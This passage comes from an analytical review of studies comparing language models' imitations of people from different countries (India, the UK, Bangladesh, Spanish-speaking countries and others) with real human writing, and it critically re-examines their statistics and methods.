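| Positive emotion | 4.5, 4.1 | 7.3, 8.3 | +0.4 | −1.0 | −1.4 | Reversal |
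| Comparisons | 3.0, 3.0 | 1.8, 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | General machine style only |

People in the UK used more words about work, money and achievement than people in India did, but GPT-4 used more words from all three categories in its posts for India. Positive emotion was slightly more common in human posts from India than in those from the UK, but more common in GPT-4's posts for the UK.

These gaps come from averages rounded to one decimal place and reported without error margins. Rounding can shift a gap by up to 0.2 points, which is as large as the entire gap for family and for religion. Those two readings are therefore very tentative, and the one for religion also depends on using differences rather than ratios.

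The larger gaps are less likely to be due to chance. If each word were an independent draw, the gap for work would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.3 points. The real margin is wider because words about one subject tend to cluster in the same posts, but it would have to be about seven times as wide to match a gap of 2.0 points.

The human differences in work and achievement words also appear in a separate set of posts from the same forums that are not inspiring. UK posts again use more of both, with 2.7% against India's 1.9% for work and 1.6% against 1.0% for achievement. The other two human differences don't hold in this set. Money words are level at 0.8%, and positive emotion is almost level, at 3.0% for India and 3.1% for the UK. Those two differences may be specific to inspiring posts or may be due to chance, so work and achievement are the most convincing reversals.

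Mistakes by the classifier that selected the human posts are unlikely to explain these results. If a quarter of the posts it labelled inspiring were actually ordinary, with the same average scores as the posts it labelled not inspiring, correcting for them would raise the human score for work to about 3.4% in India and 4.3% in the UK. That would leave India about 0.9 percentage points below the UK. Positive emotion would rise to 5.0% in India and 4.4% in the UK, still far below GPT-4's 7.3% and 8.3%.

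GPT-4 reverses the human difference between India and the UK for both work and achievement, but the errors come mainly from different countries. For work, GPT-4's score for India equals the human one, but its British posts contain half as many work words as human ones. This fits the themes, since GPT-4's British posts praised nurses, while the human ones discussed salaries. For achievement, most of the error is in the Indian posts, where GPT-4's score is nearly double the human one.

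Across the 20 categories in the published table, GPT-4's error was larger for the UK in ten, larger for India in four and equal in six. This count is rough, because some differences are no bigger than rounding error and some categories overlap, but it doesn't support the common expectation that a model will imitate a Western country better. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* found a similar pattern in survey answers from 2026 models. Asking the models for British answers changed their responses a good deal but brought them little closer to real ones, while asking for Indian answers moved them in roughly the right direction. The paper attributes this to models handling large, well-known contrasts more easily than small ones.

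In the same survey, Indian respondents gave more work-first answers than respondents in English-speaking Western countries. GPT-4's ordering of the two countries on work therefore agrees with the survey, although it reverses the order found on Reddit. GPT-4 may have been imitating a typical Indian rather than an Indian who posts on Reddit. Alternatively, the reversal may be an artefact of word counting, since the resolution to "work harder" in the generated tribute to Kalam counts towards the same category as a complaint about the office.

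GPT-4's posts scored higher than human posts for positive emotion in both countries, by 2.8 points for India and 4.2 for the UK. Most of the excess is therefore shared, and only the 1.4-point difference is country-specific. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) found a similar pattern on another subject. Three models, including GPT-4o mini, wrote mostly positive posts when posing as disabled Reddit users, although 53% of the real users' posts were negative.

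GPT-4 also wrote about men far more than about women. Human posts had between two and three male words, such as "he" or "his", for each female one. GPT-4's posts had between four and five for India and eight or nine for the UK, though rounding makes these ratios imprecise. For the UK, GPT-4 halved the share of female words from 0.4% to 0.2%, as it did for India, but it also nearly doubled the share of male words, from 0.9% to 1.7%. This is another reversal of the human pattern, in which male words were slightly more common for India than for the UK.

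### Sorting posts by country and source

Ignat and colleagues then tested whether XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, could learn to classify each post as inspiring or not, from India or the UK, and human-written or generated. When trained and tuned on 10% of the dataset, or 600 posts, the model reached an accuracy of 75.0% and an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 91.1%. With 80% of the dataset, accuracy was 89.1% and F1 was 96.3%.

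The lower figures probably count a post as correct only when all three labels are right. If each label is right 96.3% of the time and errors are independent, all three will be right for 89.3% of posts, which nearly matches the reported accuracy. The classifier therefore did better on each label than the reported accuracy suggests. It performed about equally well for both countries and for human and generated posts.

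In their 2024 paper, Ignat and colleagues also tried a random forest, a simpler kind of classifier, using only word frequencies. It still scored between 88% and 99%, so the task did not require much understanding of the text. Names such as "Chennai" or "London" could identify the country, and a missing apostrophe or a run of praise could hint at whether a person or GPT-4 wrote the post. High accuracy on the country label therefore shows that GPT-4 included local markers, which was already clear from the themes. A harder test would be to train a classifier only on human posts, with place names removed, and then use it to assign GPT-4's posts to a country. If the accuracy fell sharply, GPT-4's posts would lack the subtler differences between Indian and British writing.

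### One topic and one old model

Inspiring posts invite praise and heroes, so they may bring out a model's positive tone more than posts about trains or rent. They also leave out much of what people argue about online. Pagan and colleagues found that the gaps in subject matter between models and real users were widest on Reddit, where politics, aggression and power stood out. A dataset of inspiring posts with the toxic ones removed can provide little evidence about whether those gaps differ between India and the UK.

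The keyword search may also have affected the two countries differently. Ignat and colleagues point out that people in some cultures are less open about what inspires them and may convey it through a story instead of naming it. If that is more common in India, the search missed more of the most typical Indian posts. Collecting posts mainly in English had a similar effect. Fewer than a tenth of the posts mixed English with Tamil, and Indians who post in Hindi or Marathi had little chance of being included.

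Newer models may do better, but greater general ability doesn't guarantee it. When Borah and colleagues compared human and generated questions, GPT-5's questions were further from the human style than those of the older GPT-4o. Repeating the India–UK study would take little work, since the human posts and the prompts already exist. New human posts would make a better baseline, because the original dataset has been public since 2024 and newer models may have been trained on it.

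## Comparisons across many countries and cities

Ignat and colleagues compared only two countries, so they could not tell whether GPT-4's errors were part of a wider pattern, such as a better fit for Western countries. Comparisons across many places can test this, but they usually have fewer texts per place, and the texts are questions, comments or self-descriptions rather than full posts.

### How people and models phrase questions

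For their comparison with Yahoo! Answers, Borah and colleagues had six models pose as a person from each of the 18 countries and write ten questions on each of 16 topics. The first part of the framework, which Borah and colleagues call CUEST, scores four features of style:

- Ambiguity: how many words have several meanings or grammatical roles, such as "bank" or "play".
- Rhetorical devices: repetition, alliteration, comparisons and questions that expect no answer.
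- Open-endedness: the share of questions that start with a word like "what" or "how" and have no direct answer.
- Cohesion: how closely neighbouring sentences are linked, through shared words, similar meaning or words like "however".

People's questions scored higher for ambiguity and cohesion, and the models' questions were more open-ended. The cohesion score compares neighbouring sentences, so a one-sentence question has nothing to compare. People may have scored higher on cohesion because some of them added a sentence of background.

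The countries differed much more in the human questions. The standard deviation was 0.0785 for people and 0.029 for models, so the spread for models was only 37% of the spread for people. This flattening is slightly stronger than what Eriksson and colleagues found for everyday norms, where the spread for models was 43% to 49% of the human spread.

Some of the human spread is sampling error, however, because six of the countries have fewer than 100 human questions. For a feature found in half of all questions, chance alone would give these 18 countries a spread of about 0.045, even if they did not differ. Removing this would leave a human spread of about 0.065, still more than twice the models' figure. The models therefore probably do flatten differences between countries, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

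The models matched human style most closely in Western countries (here Europe, North America and Australia) and least closely in East Asia. In a second comparison, based on LIWC scores, every model was also closer to human posts in the West.

Uneven sample sizes may again explain part of this. All six countries with fewer than 100 human questions are in Asia or Latin America, and the seven Western countries average 324, compared with 199 for the other eleven. Small samples make the human score noisier, and a noisy score tends to lie further from the model's score, which makes the model look worse for that country. But small samples can't explain every poor match. Borah and colleagues list the Philippines as one, and it has 476 human questions.

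The models also differed from one another. In the table, a lower distance means a style closer to people's, and a higher correlation means more similar interests.

| Model | Distance from human style | Correlation with human topic ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.28 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | −0.29 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.29 | −0.16 |
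| GPT-5 | 0.42 | −0.22 |

Five of the six models are almost level on style, and GPT-5 is far behind, mainly because of its open-ended questions and rhetorical devices. Borah and colleagues suggest that larger models get heavier post-training, which pushes their writing towards a generic, Western norm. That is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing base models with their post-trained versions.

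There is also some reason to doubt the GPT-5 result. When Borah and colleagues asked GPT-5 yes-or-no questions about etiquette and named the country, it got only 54% right, compared with 70% for the much smaller Llama 3 8B. A score that low may be due to a problem with the prompts or settings.

### Why interests show no regional pattern

Western countries have no such advantage on topics. Borah and colleagues examined individual countries using Llama 3 8B, the model with the best average. Its rankings were closest to human rankings for Argentina, France and Brazil, and correlated negatively with them for Mexico and the UK.

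Borah and colleagues suggest that the model matches people best where their interests fit a stereotype. In Argentina, people and the model both put family and entertainment first. In Mexico, people asked most about pets and travel, while the model again put family and music at the top.

The two results can differ because the style scores measure how a question is phrased, while the topic rankings measure what people want to know. A model may have learned phrasing from English-language text, much of it Western, but what people want to know could vary as much between two Western countries as between East and West.

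The topic result is also much weaker evidence. With 16 topics, a correlation for one country must reach about 0.5 or −0.5 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. Many of the human rankings also appear to be tied topics listed alphabetically.

Those ties would affect some models more than others. Of the 16 topics, arts comes first alphabetically, and politics and society come 14th and 15th. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both put politics, news and society at the top for the UK, so an alphabetical human list would make their rankings look almost entirely wrong. Llama 3 8B put arts among its leading topics for 12 of the 18 countries, which would help its score. Its small lead may therefore have little to do with how well it matches what people in each country care about.

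### Textbook cultures and real people

Most of the seven expectations that Borah and colleagues took from theories of culture did not clearly hold in the human-written questions. Mexico and Taiwan scored highest for individualism, although the theory describes both as collectivist. Questions from Germany and France suggested rote learning, while those from Vietnam and China suggested a more exploratory style, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

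One of the failures may be a labelling error. According to Edward Hall's theory, people in Asia and Latin America communicate indirectly and rely on context, while Westerners are more explicit. Borah and colleagues report that human questions relied most on context in Indonesia, Mexico and Argentina, and least in Italy, Germany and France. This fits Hall's theory, but they mark it as a mismatch, so either the description or the label must be wrong.

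The paper concludes that people depart from traditional stereotypes while models fall back on them. Its table supports this only for Llama 3 8B, which showed the expected contrast between individualist and collectivist countries when people did not. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 also differ from people, but not by following the stereotypes. Claude Sonnet 4 failed five of the seven expectations, and GPT-5 gave mixed results on six.

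A study that uses a cultural theory in place of a human baseline can misjudge a model. Llama 3 8B would pass a test of individualism based on the theory because its output differs from what people wrote on Yahoo! Answers.

### What the prompt asked for

The clearest stereotyping in CUEST is in the content of the questions. People often asked about other countries. For example, one person in the UK asked how the world would differ if Britain had won the War of 1812, and one in Brazil asked which side others would cheer for in a war between the US and Russia. Llama 3 8B's questions were mostly about life in its assigned country, such as common reasons for divorce in the UK or how French couples celebrate their first anniversary.

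Borah and colleagues attribute this to post-training and to the large share of Western text in the training data. A simpler explanation is that the prompt called for questions based on "cultural context", an instruction Yahoo users never received. A question about British divorce is a reasonable response to that instruction. The examples also come from reading one model's questions, with no count of how often each kind occurred.

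A fairer test would indicate the country without asking the model to reflect its culture. Removing every sign of the country could leave the model without enough context to answer. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked GPT-4o questions without explicit cultural context, it declined to answer 64% of those about cities and 32% of those about names. But a weak cue may be enough. In their tests, placing one word related to the culture before a question in the local language recovered much of the accuracy that models otherwise reached only when told the country.

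### Reddit comments for 14 places

Malik and colleagues gave models a more natural cue by having them reply to real posts from local forums. The study covered 14 places, including Paris, Mumbai, Texas, Scotland and South Korea. It used GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B, all current in early 2024. For each place, the researchers compared the mix of seven styles, such as cheerful, judgmental and direct, in human and generated comments.

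The contrast between models was most striking in Paris, where GPT-3.5's Kullback-Leibler divergence from human comments was 8.78, about 30 times Llama 3's 0.29. Most of that difference arises because three styles that people used were absent from GPT-3.5's Parisian comments, and missing styles raise this measure sharply.

A simpler measure is the share of a model's style mix that would have to move to another category to match the human mix. For Paris, this share is 50% with GPT-3.5 and 23% with Llama 3. The table gives the averages calculated from the published style shares.

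| Places | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, Britain and Australia (9) | 35% | 27% | 24% |
| Continental Europe and Asia (5) | 46% | 30% | 26% |
| All 14 | 39% | 28% | 24% |

The measure also changes which model looks worst. In Malik and colleagues' figures, GPT-3.5 has the highest divergence in only 8 of the 14 places, although they write that it consistently has the highest. By the simpler measure, GPT-3.5 is furthest from people in 13 of the 14.

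All three models fit the mainly English-speaking Western places better, which agrees with the style results from CUEST. But the difference is substantial only for GPT-3.5, and five places are too few to represent continental Europe and Asia. The comments are in English, so r/korea represents people who discuss South Korea in English, not the much larger number who post in Korean.

Unlike the questions in CUEST, GPT-3.5's comments exaggerated some differences between places. The share of people's comments that were cheerful ranged from 0% in Texas to 32% in Mumbai, while GPT-3.5's ranged from 0% in Singapore to 68% in Paris. GPT-3.5's share was usually higher where people's was higher (a correlation of 0.92 across the 14 places), but its spread was 2.4 times as large.

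This doesn't show that GPT-3.5 had learned how people in each city write, because it replied to the same posts, and cheerful posts invite cheerful replies. Malik and colleagues also collected GPT-3.5 comments without a persona in the prompt. In 12 of the 14 places, the divergence between comments with and without the local persona was below 0.2, and for Mumbai it was only 0.04. Most of the variation between places therefore came from the posts. Paris was the main exception, with a divergence of 1.53.

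Malik and colleagues conclude that the models' styles are not drastically different from those of people in the same groups, although some differences are distinct. This seems fair for Llama 3, which has about three-quarters of its style mix in the right categories, but it is generous to GPT-3.5. Two samples of human comments from the same forum would also differ somewhat, and without that comparison it is uncertain how good either model's result is.

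### Self-descriptions for 73 countries

The widest comparison produced the most optimistic result. In *On the Cultural Sensitivity of Large Language Models*, a 2024 conference paper, Luo, Du and Qiu asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to imagine being someone from each of 73 countries and regions and to write ten statements beginning "I am". Psychologists use this exercise to study how people see themselves. In earlier human studies, people from collectivist societies mentioned their families, roles and communities more often than people from individualist ones did.

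GPT-4 then classified which statements were social in this sense. Countries that scored higher on a standard index of individualism tended to have a smaller share of social statements, with a correlation of −0.35 for GPT-3.5 and −0.37 for GPT-4. In GPT-4's statements, the social share averaged 33% for the 20 most individualist entries in the published table and 42% for the 20 least individualist. This difference is in the expected direction, but the index accounts for only about 14% of the variation between countries.

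Luo and colleagues report a stronger correlation, −0.52, when research assistants judged GPT-4's statements. However, the human ratings in their published table have a correlation of only about −0.07 with the index, so either the table or the reported result must contain an error.

Some countries also don't fit the pattern. GPT-4's social share was 25% for Japan and 36% for the United States, the reverse of the usual finding in studies of people in those two countries.

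Luo and colleagues conclude that the models have probably developed a deep and general representation of how individualism shapes people's self-image. Their evidence can't establish that, because they collected no statements from people and could only test the models against a theory. Relying on such a test is risky because, as CUEST shows, a model can match the theory better than people do.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 relied on clichés about traditional culture. Its Australian persona liked barbecues, Vegemite and kangaroos, and its Swiss persona was punctual and loved cheese, chocolate and yodelling. GPT-4 counted many remarks about national heritage as social, including the one about yodelling, so clichés could raise a country's score without any insight into how people there see themselves.

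### How much is general machine style

Some of the differences in all these comparisons would remain even if no prompt mentioned a country. In *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication*, the published version of the computational Turing test study, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) gave nine models descriptions of individual users' interests and writing styles. A classifier still separated the models' replies from human ones with at least 87% accuracy on X, Bluesky and Reddit. After the researchers adjusted the models and prompts, accuracy was still 70% to 80%.

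Replies written with a persona describing the user were as easy to detect as those written without one, and sometimes easier. Llama 3.1 70B did no better than much smaller models. Emotional tone was the most persistent sign that a model had written a reply, and models tuned to follow instructions wrote less toxic text than people did. The models tested had up to 70 billion parameters and did not include the strongest commercial systems, and the Reddit posts all came from r/politics.

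Other studies found the same agreeable tone. In *Who are you, ChatGPT?*, Sotto Porat and Rabinovich (2025) had six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, answer questions from 175 subreddits. They told the models to behave like several social media users but didn't specify a country. Personality classifiers rated the generated answers as more agreeable and less neurotic than the human ones. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* also found that generated replies on X had too much positive emotion and overly complex sentences.

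Researchers who study only one country can easily mistake a model's generally positive tone for a cultural error. Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025), in *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, asked people in Bangladesh and model-generated Bangladeshi personas the same culturally specific questions. The models' answers were more positive, but because the study covered only one country, this could simply be how the models write in general.

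In all 14 places that Malik and colleagues studied, GPT-3.5 wrote in a less judgmental and less inquiring style than people did. Subtracting its average error across the places from its error for each one reduces the share of the style mix in the wrong category from 39% to 21%. By this rough estimate, nearly half of the error comes from a general machine style common to all the places.

The shared part may be larger in CUEST. The models' distances from human style, 0.25 to 0.42, are three to five times the spread between countries in human style. If both figures use the same scale, a model's questions for India differ more from human questions from India than those differ from human questions from a typical other country.

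A model could also flatten differences between countries by making all users write more alike. Pagan and colleagues compared replies to the same Reddit post on a scale where higher values mean more similar content. Replies that a model wrote for different users had a median similarity of about 0.36, compared with 0.19 for replies by two real people. Such uniformity would probably make countries more alike too, even if the model had no particular difficulty with culture.

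Researchers can distinguish a general loss of variety from a loss of country-specific differences by comparing the difference between countries with the variation among people within each country. If a model halves both, it has made everyone more alike, but the countries are still as distinct relative to their own populations as before. If it halves the variation among people but cuts the difference between countries to a tenth, it has also lost something specific to the countries.

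### Separating a group's style from its label

Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied social class with a design that would also be useful for comparing countries. For *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, they collected 3,677 Reddit posts and 1,094 YouTube captions from lower-class and upper-class communities. They gave four models, including GPT-5, the first 25 words of each text, asked them to write the rest, and compared the continuations with the originals on 94 features of language.

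The study used three prompts. The first only told the model to continue the text, the second told it to keep the same style, and the third also gave the writer's social class. The first two show what a model picks up from a writing sample, and the third shows what stating the class adds.

When given just the writing, the models adapted only slightly, and instructing them to keep the same style made little difference. Telling them the writer's social class made the two groups' texts more distinct, but often inaccurately. On Reddit, for example, people in upper-class communities used slightly longer words, and all four models exaggerated this difference when told the class.

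People in the upper-class communities wrote shorter posts, but Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 30B wrote longer texts for those communities, especially when given the label. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5 wrote about twice as much as people for both classes, which again reflects general machine style.

There is much less evidence that models imitate the upper class better. It comes from a single test, in which Gemma saw the first 80 words of each post and matched upper-class posts more closely than lower-class ones. The class groups are also approximate. Bassignana and colleagues identified lower-class writers through forums about poverty and thrift, and upper-class writers through hobbies such as golf and sailing. Some of the differences in style may come from those subjects, since the same person would write differently about needing help with rent than about a boat.

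A country study could use the same three prompts with the opening words of Indian and British posts. If the model's texts differed between the countries as the human posts do, even without a country label, the model would have picked up cues from the opening words. If they differed only when the prompt named India or Britain, the difference would depend on what the model associates with the country's name.

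Researchers could also pair personas with posts from other cities, so that a model replies to a post from Mumbai as a Londoner and to one from London as a Mumbaikar. This would separate differences due to the post's subject and tone from those due to what the model associates with the persona's city. Malik and colleagues' comparison with no persona is a step towards this, but it doesn't test whether a persona from the wrong city would have worked just as well.

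## What local readers and dialect experts find

Counting local words does not show whether they are the right ones. In a GPT-4 story about a wedding in Kolkata, the decorations include a rangoli, a floor pattern. A tool that counts Indian vocabulary would score the word as a success, but an Indian reader objected that the local art has its own name, alpana, and that the story had replaced a regional custom with a generic Indian one. *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) collects this objection and many others like it. In other examples, a wedding guest wears the mundavalya, an ornament reserved for the bride and groom, and stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar sell chicken, although selling meat there would violate religious custom.

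Language models are poor substitutes for local judges. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked errors in 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice written by three models, including GPT-5 mini. Ten models then tried to find the errors the native speakers had agreed on. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an F1 score of only 0.51. No model found more than 48% of the errors people had spotted without a model's help.

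The models caught grammar and factual errors better than errors that depend on local associations. In one Bangladeshi story, a character sits in a coffee shop instead of the roadside tea stall local readers would expect. A story set in Indonesia presents jasmine as a pleasant city smell, but Indonesians associate it with funerals and ceremonies.

Most of the evidence from local judges concerns stories, descriptions, answers to questions or single words, not social media posts. Posts should contain the same kinds of error, since a post about a wedding can attribute a custom to the wrong place just as a story can. The error rates are probably different, because stories are longer and the prompts often ask for local detail that an ordinary post doesn't need.

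### Stories set in 71 Indian places

Bhagat and colleagues first asked 24 people in India to read GPT-4's stories about festivals, weddings, childhood and daily life in their own regions. They sorted the readers' objections into seven categories.

| Category | Example from a story |
|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wears the bride and groom's ornament |
| Unlikely scenario | The streets of Pune are decorated for one couple's wedding |
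| Cliché | Filter coffee is a staple of every South Indian household |
| Oversimplification | A Kolkata wedding has a rangoli instead of an alpana |
| Factual error | A desert begins at the edge of Jodhpur |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | An aunt is called "phuphaji", which means an uncle |
| Logical error | The priest at a Hindu temple is called Father Thomas |

Clichés resemble exaggeration and oversimplifications resemble flattening, but both occur within one country. One reader said, "I would say the writer is not from India", which fits Wang and Morgenstern's argument that persona prompts bring out what outsiders think of a group.

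In the main study, 108 annotators from 71 Indian cities, towns and villages each read five stories set in the place they knew best. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the stories in English and 13 Indic languages. The annotators marked 2,925 errors in the 540 stories, an average of 5.4 per story, and found at least one error in 88% of the stories.

That looks far worse than the result for inspiring posts, where Ignat and colleagues judged 98% of a sample to be correct apart from typos. Length explains part of the difference. The prompts asked for stories of about 1,000 words, and at the same error rate per word, 67-word posts would average about 0.36 errors each. Stricter judging probably explains the rest. The annotators knew the exact town and also marked clichés and unlikely scenes, which a check for factual mistakes would miss. But only one person read each story,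 so some of the errors may be matters of opinion.

Stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil had 56% more errors than those in English. Stories in nine languages with less training text, such as Marathi and Urdu, had about four times as many errors as those in English. Most of the increase came from bad spelling, grammar and word choice. Cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.4 in the nine languages, probably because those stories contained fewer local details to get wrong.

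*JuICE* shows a similar pattern in other countries. The table gives average errors per text, calculated from the published totals, which include language errors.

| Country | Texts in English | Texts in the main local language |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.4 | – |
| Bangladesh | 5.4 | 11.6 |
| Indonesia | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| South Korea | 6.7 | 7.4 |

Among the English texts, those for the United States had the fewest errors. However, different people judged each country's texts, so some of the gap between countries may reflect how strict the judges were.

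Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people also had about one more error each than stories set in cities of over a million. Cultural and factual errors rose the most, so weaker language skills are unlikely to be the main reason. Comparing whole countries would miss this difference, especially if the human posts came mainly from big-city forums.

Comparing models by their number of errors can also be misleading, because a vague story contains few details that could be wrong. Bhagat and colleagues therefore used GPT-4 to count the culturally specific items in each story, such as dishes, clothes and rituals.

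| Model | Errors per story | Local items per story | Share of local items wrong | How relatable (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4% | 2.7 |

Llama 3.3 made the fewest errors per story, but it also included the fewest local items. Gemini 2.5 Pro included almost twice as many local items, got a smaller share of them wrong, and wrote the stories that readers found most relatable. A model that writes posts could likewise avoid errors by leaving out anything local, which would make countries look more alike.

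### Right in a quiz, wrong in a story

To test whether the models made these errors because they lacked the relevant knowledge, Bhagat and colleagues turned the errors into 1,683 quiz questions, 568 in English and the rest in Indic languages. For example, one story included pakhala, a fermented rice dish, in a wedding feast. The matching question was which of three dishes from Odisha people don't usually serve at weddings.

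On average, the six models answered 76.9% of the English questions and 59.8% of the Indic ones correctly. The averages were almost the same (76% and 60%) on questions based only on each model's own errors. Guessing cannot explain the English result, because fewer than half of the English questions offered a choice of answers, and guessing on all of those would give a score of about 22% at most.

Bhagat and colleagues conclude that the models often have the right knowledge but fail to apply it when they write. This is plausible because a question about wedding food cues the relevant fact, while a model writing a story must recall it without a cue, along with dozens of other details.

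Chance may explain part of the puzzle, however, because models pick their words partly at random. Suppose a model chooses a suitable wedding dish four times in five. If it is then quizzed only on the stories it got wrong, it will answer correctly about four times in five. It would appear more accurate in quizzes than in stories, even if it were equally reliable in both. Having each model write the same story several times would show which errors recur.

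### What people consider central to their culture

A text can be free of errors and still emphasise the wrong things. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) compared people's priorities with models' descriptions for Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico and South Korea. Survey respondents named the artifacts, practices or other attributes they considered most important in their culture, and a model sorted their answers into 11 facets, such as cuisine, sports and religious rituals. Architecture and physical spaces received 45% of the labels on average, ranging from 32% in Brazil to 56% in Japan. Cuisine ranged from 1% in India to 14% in France.

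Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku then each wrote 425 responses about each country's culture, and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded which facets each response mentioned. GPT-4o's responses were closest to people's priorities for France, Italy and Mexico, and Gemini's were closest for the other six countries. GPT-4o's and Claude's responses tended to match people's priorities less well for countries culturally further from the United States, but Gemini's showed no significant trend.

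All three models spread their attention much more evenly over the facets than people did. Their errors were also very similar, with correlations of about 0.97 between models. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues suggest that the models share a "tourist gaze", an outsider's view of culture learned from similar web text.

The method probably accounts for much of this agreement. Many people gave short answers, such as "accents" or "Berlin wall", which fit only one or two facets. A model's long description may mention food, buildings, festivals and customs, and each facet counts once, however much space it gets. Long descriptions therefore tend towards an even profile, with about 9% for each facet. Two models with even profiles will have the same errors when compared with people, whether or not they describe the country as a tourist would.

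The link with distance from the United States is uncertain for the same reason. An even profile matches people's answers best where those answers are spread out, and the French and German answers were less concentrated on architecture than those from India, Indonesia or Japan. A fairer test would ask the models the survey question itself and limit their answers to a sentence or two.

### Bangladeshi personas and real Bangladeshis

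Prama and colleagues, who found that models assigned Bangladeshi personas were more positive than real people, also asked local judges to rate the answers. Seven models, including GPT-5, answered as eight personas: a man, a woman, a Muslim, a Hindu, a Christian, a Buddhist and a supporter of each of the two main political parties. A sociologist wrote the 100 questions, which covered politics, religion and gender, and real people who fitted each persona also answered them.

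Three Bangladeshi annotators judged whether each answer was full or partial. They rated about 87% of the human answers as full, compared with 61.7% for GPT-5, the best model, and 37.3% for Jamba 1.5 Large, the worst. The human answers also scored higher than every model's for credibility and empathy. Their average credibility score was 6.21 out of 7, compared with 5.48 for GPT-5.

One question was who should be called the father of the nation and who declared Bangladesh's independence in 1971. A real supporter of the Bangladesh Nationalist Party accused the rival Awami League of distorting history and credited Ziaur Rahman, an army officer, with the declaration. GPT-5, posing as a supporter of the same party, replied much more mildly that nobody should monopolise the title and that the war was a collective effort.

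The ratings are less convincing. When GPT-5 answered as an Awami League supporter, it made much the same points as the human supporter, but the annotators rated its answer partial and the human's full. Differences between personas are also uncertain. GPT-5 passed 73% of the time as a man and 60% as a woman, a difference of only four answers on the 30 gender questions.

Prama and colleagues measured positivity with a dictionary that rates words from 1 (sad) to 9 (happy). The models' answers averaged 5.99 and the human answers 5.60. The models used words such as "harmony" and "freedom" more often than people did, and words such as "violence" and "corruption" less often. The calculation left out words rated between 4 and 6, so the scores describe only the emotional words in the answers.

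Like other word counts, the dictionary also ignores context. "Liberation" was one of the happy words that the models used more, but in Bangladesh it is also part of the name of the 1971 Liberation War, a topic in the questions. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since GPT-4's posts for India and the UK also showed extra positive emotion.

### Which country's Spanish models know best

Spanish is well suited to testing regional vocabulary because linguists have recorded which words each country uses. Kawasaki (2026), in *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries*, tested ten models with a database of 934 items, such as "car" (usually *coche* in Spain but *carro* in much of Latin America). Each prompt told the model it was from a particular country. In one test, the model was given a word and answered yes or no to whether it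 usually used it. In the other, it chose all the words it would use from a list.

The second test measures the overlap between the model's choices and the words in the database. Suppose the list for "car" has six words, of which Argentines mainly use *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche*, and the model picks *auto* and *carro*. Together, the two sets contain four different words and share one, so the overlap is 0.25. Two random picks would do about as well on average, so Kawasaki's correction for chance turns this into a score of 0. A perfect answer scores 1.

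GPT-4o scored highest on this test, with only 0.346. Nine of the ten models did best on the vocabulary of Spain, as did eight in the yes-or-no test. The amount of web text from a country was generally the better predictor of how well the models did on its words in the yes-or-no test, while similarity to the vocabulary of Spain was the better predictor when they chose from a list.

Equatorial Guinea has the least web text of the 21 countries, and the models' average score for it was the lowest in the yes-or-no test. But it ranked third when the models chose from a list. Its vocabulary is close to Spain's, so the models may have done well on that test by picking the words they would pick for Spain, without knowing much about Equatorial Guinea.

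All ten models did worst on Chile when choosing from a list, although Chile has the fourth-largest amount of web text. Kawasaki notes that Chile's vocabulary is unusually far from Spain's. The answer key may be another reason, because the better models had almost no advantage on Chile. Scores for Chile all fell between 0.125 and 0.152, while overall scores ranged from 0.210 to 0.346. Kawasaki acknowledges that flaws in the database may contribute to differences between countries.

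An earlier test also casts doubt on the result for Chile. In *Es igual pero no es lo mismo*, Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 30 multiple-choice questions, 20 on grammar and 10 on vocabulary, for each of seven varieties of Spanish. GPT-4o got nine of the ten Chilean vocabulary questions right. The table shows total scores out of 30, after deductions for wrong answers.

| Variety | GPT-4o | Average of nine models |
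|---|---|---|
| Spain | 28.5 | 20.2 |
| River Plate (including Argentina) | 27.1 | 11.7 |
| Chile | 20.4 | 11.7 |
| Caribbean mainland | 19.3 | 9.9 |
| Caribbean islands | 18.2 | 8.7 |
| Andes | 17.6 | 8.2 |
| Mexico and Central America | 17.5 | 8.6 |

Spain again came first, and Mexico and Central America did poorly despite their many speakers. Mayor-Rocher and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between a variety's average score and the amount of web text from its countries. But they tested only seven varieties, and Spain scored so far above the others that it alone could account for most of the correlation. The average scores of the six American varieties are too close together, and the test too short, to show much about the effect of web text.

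### Knowing a regional word and using it

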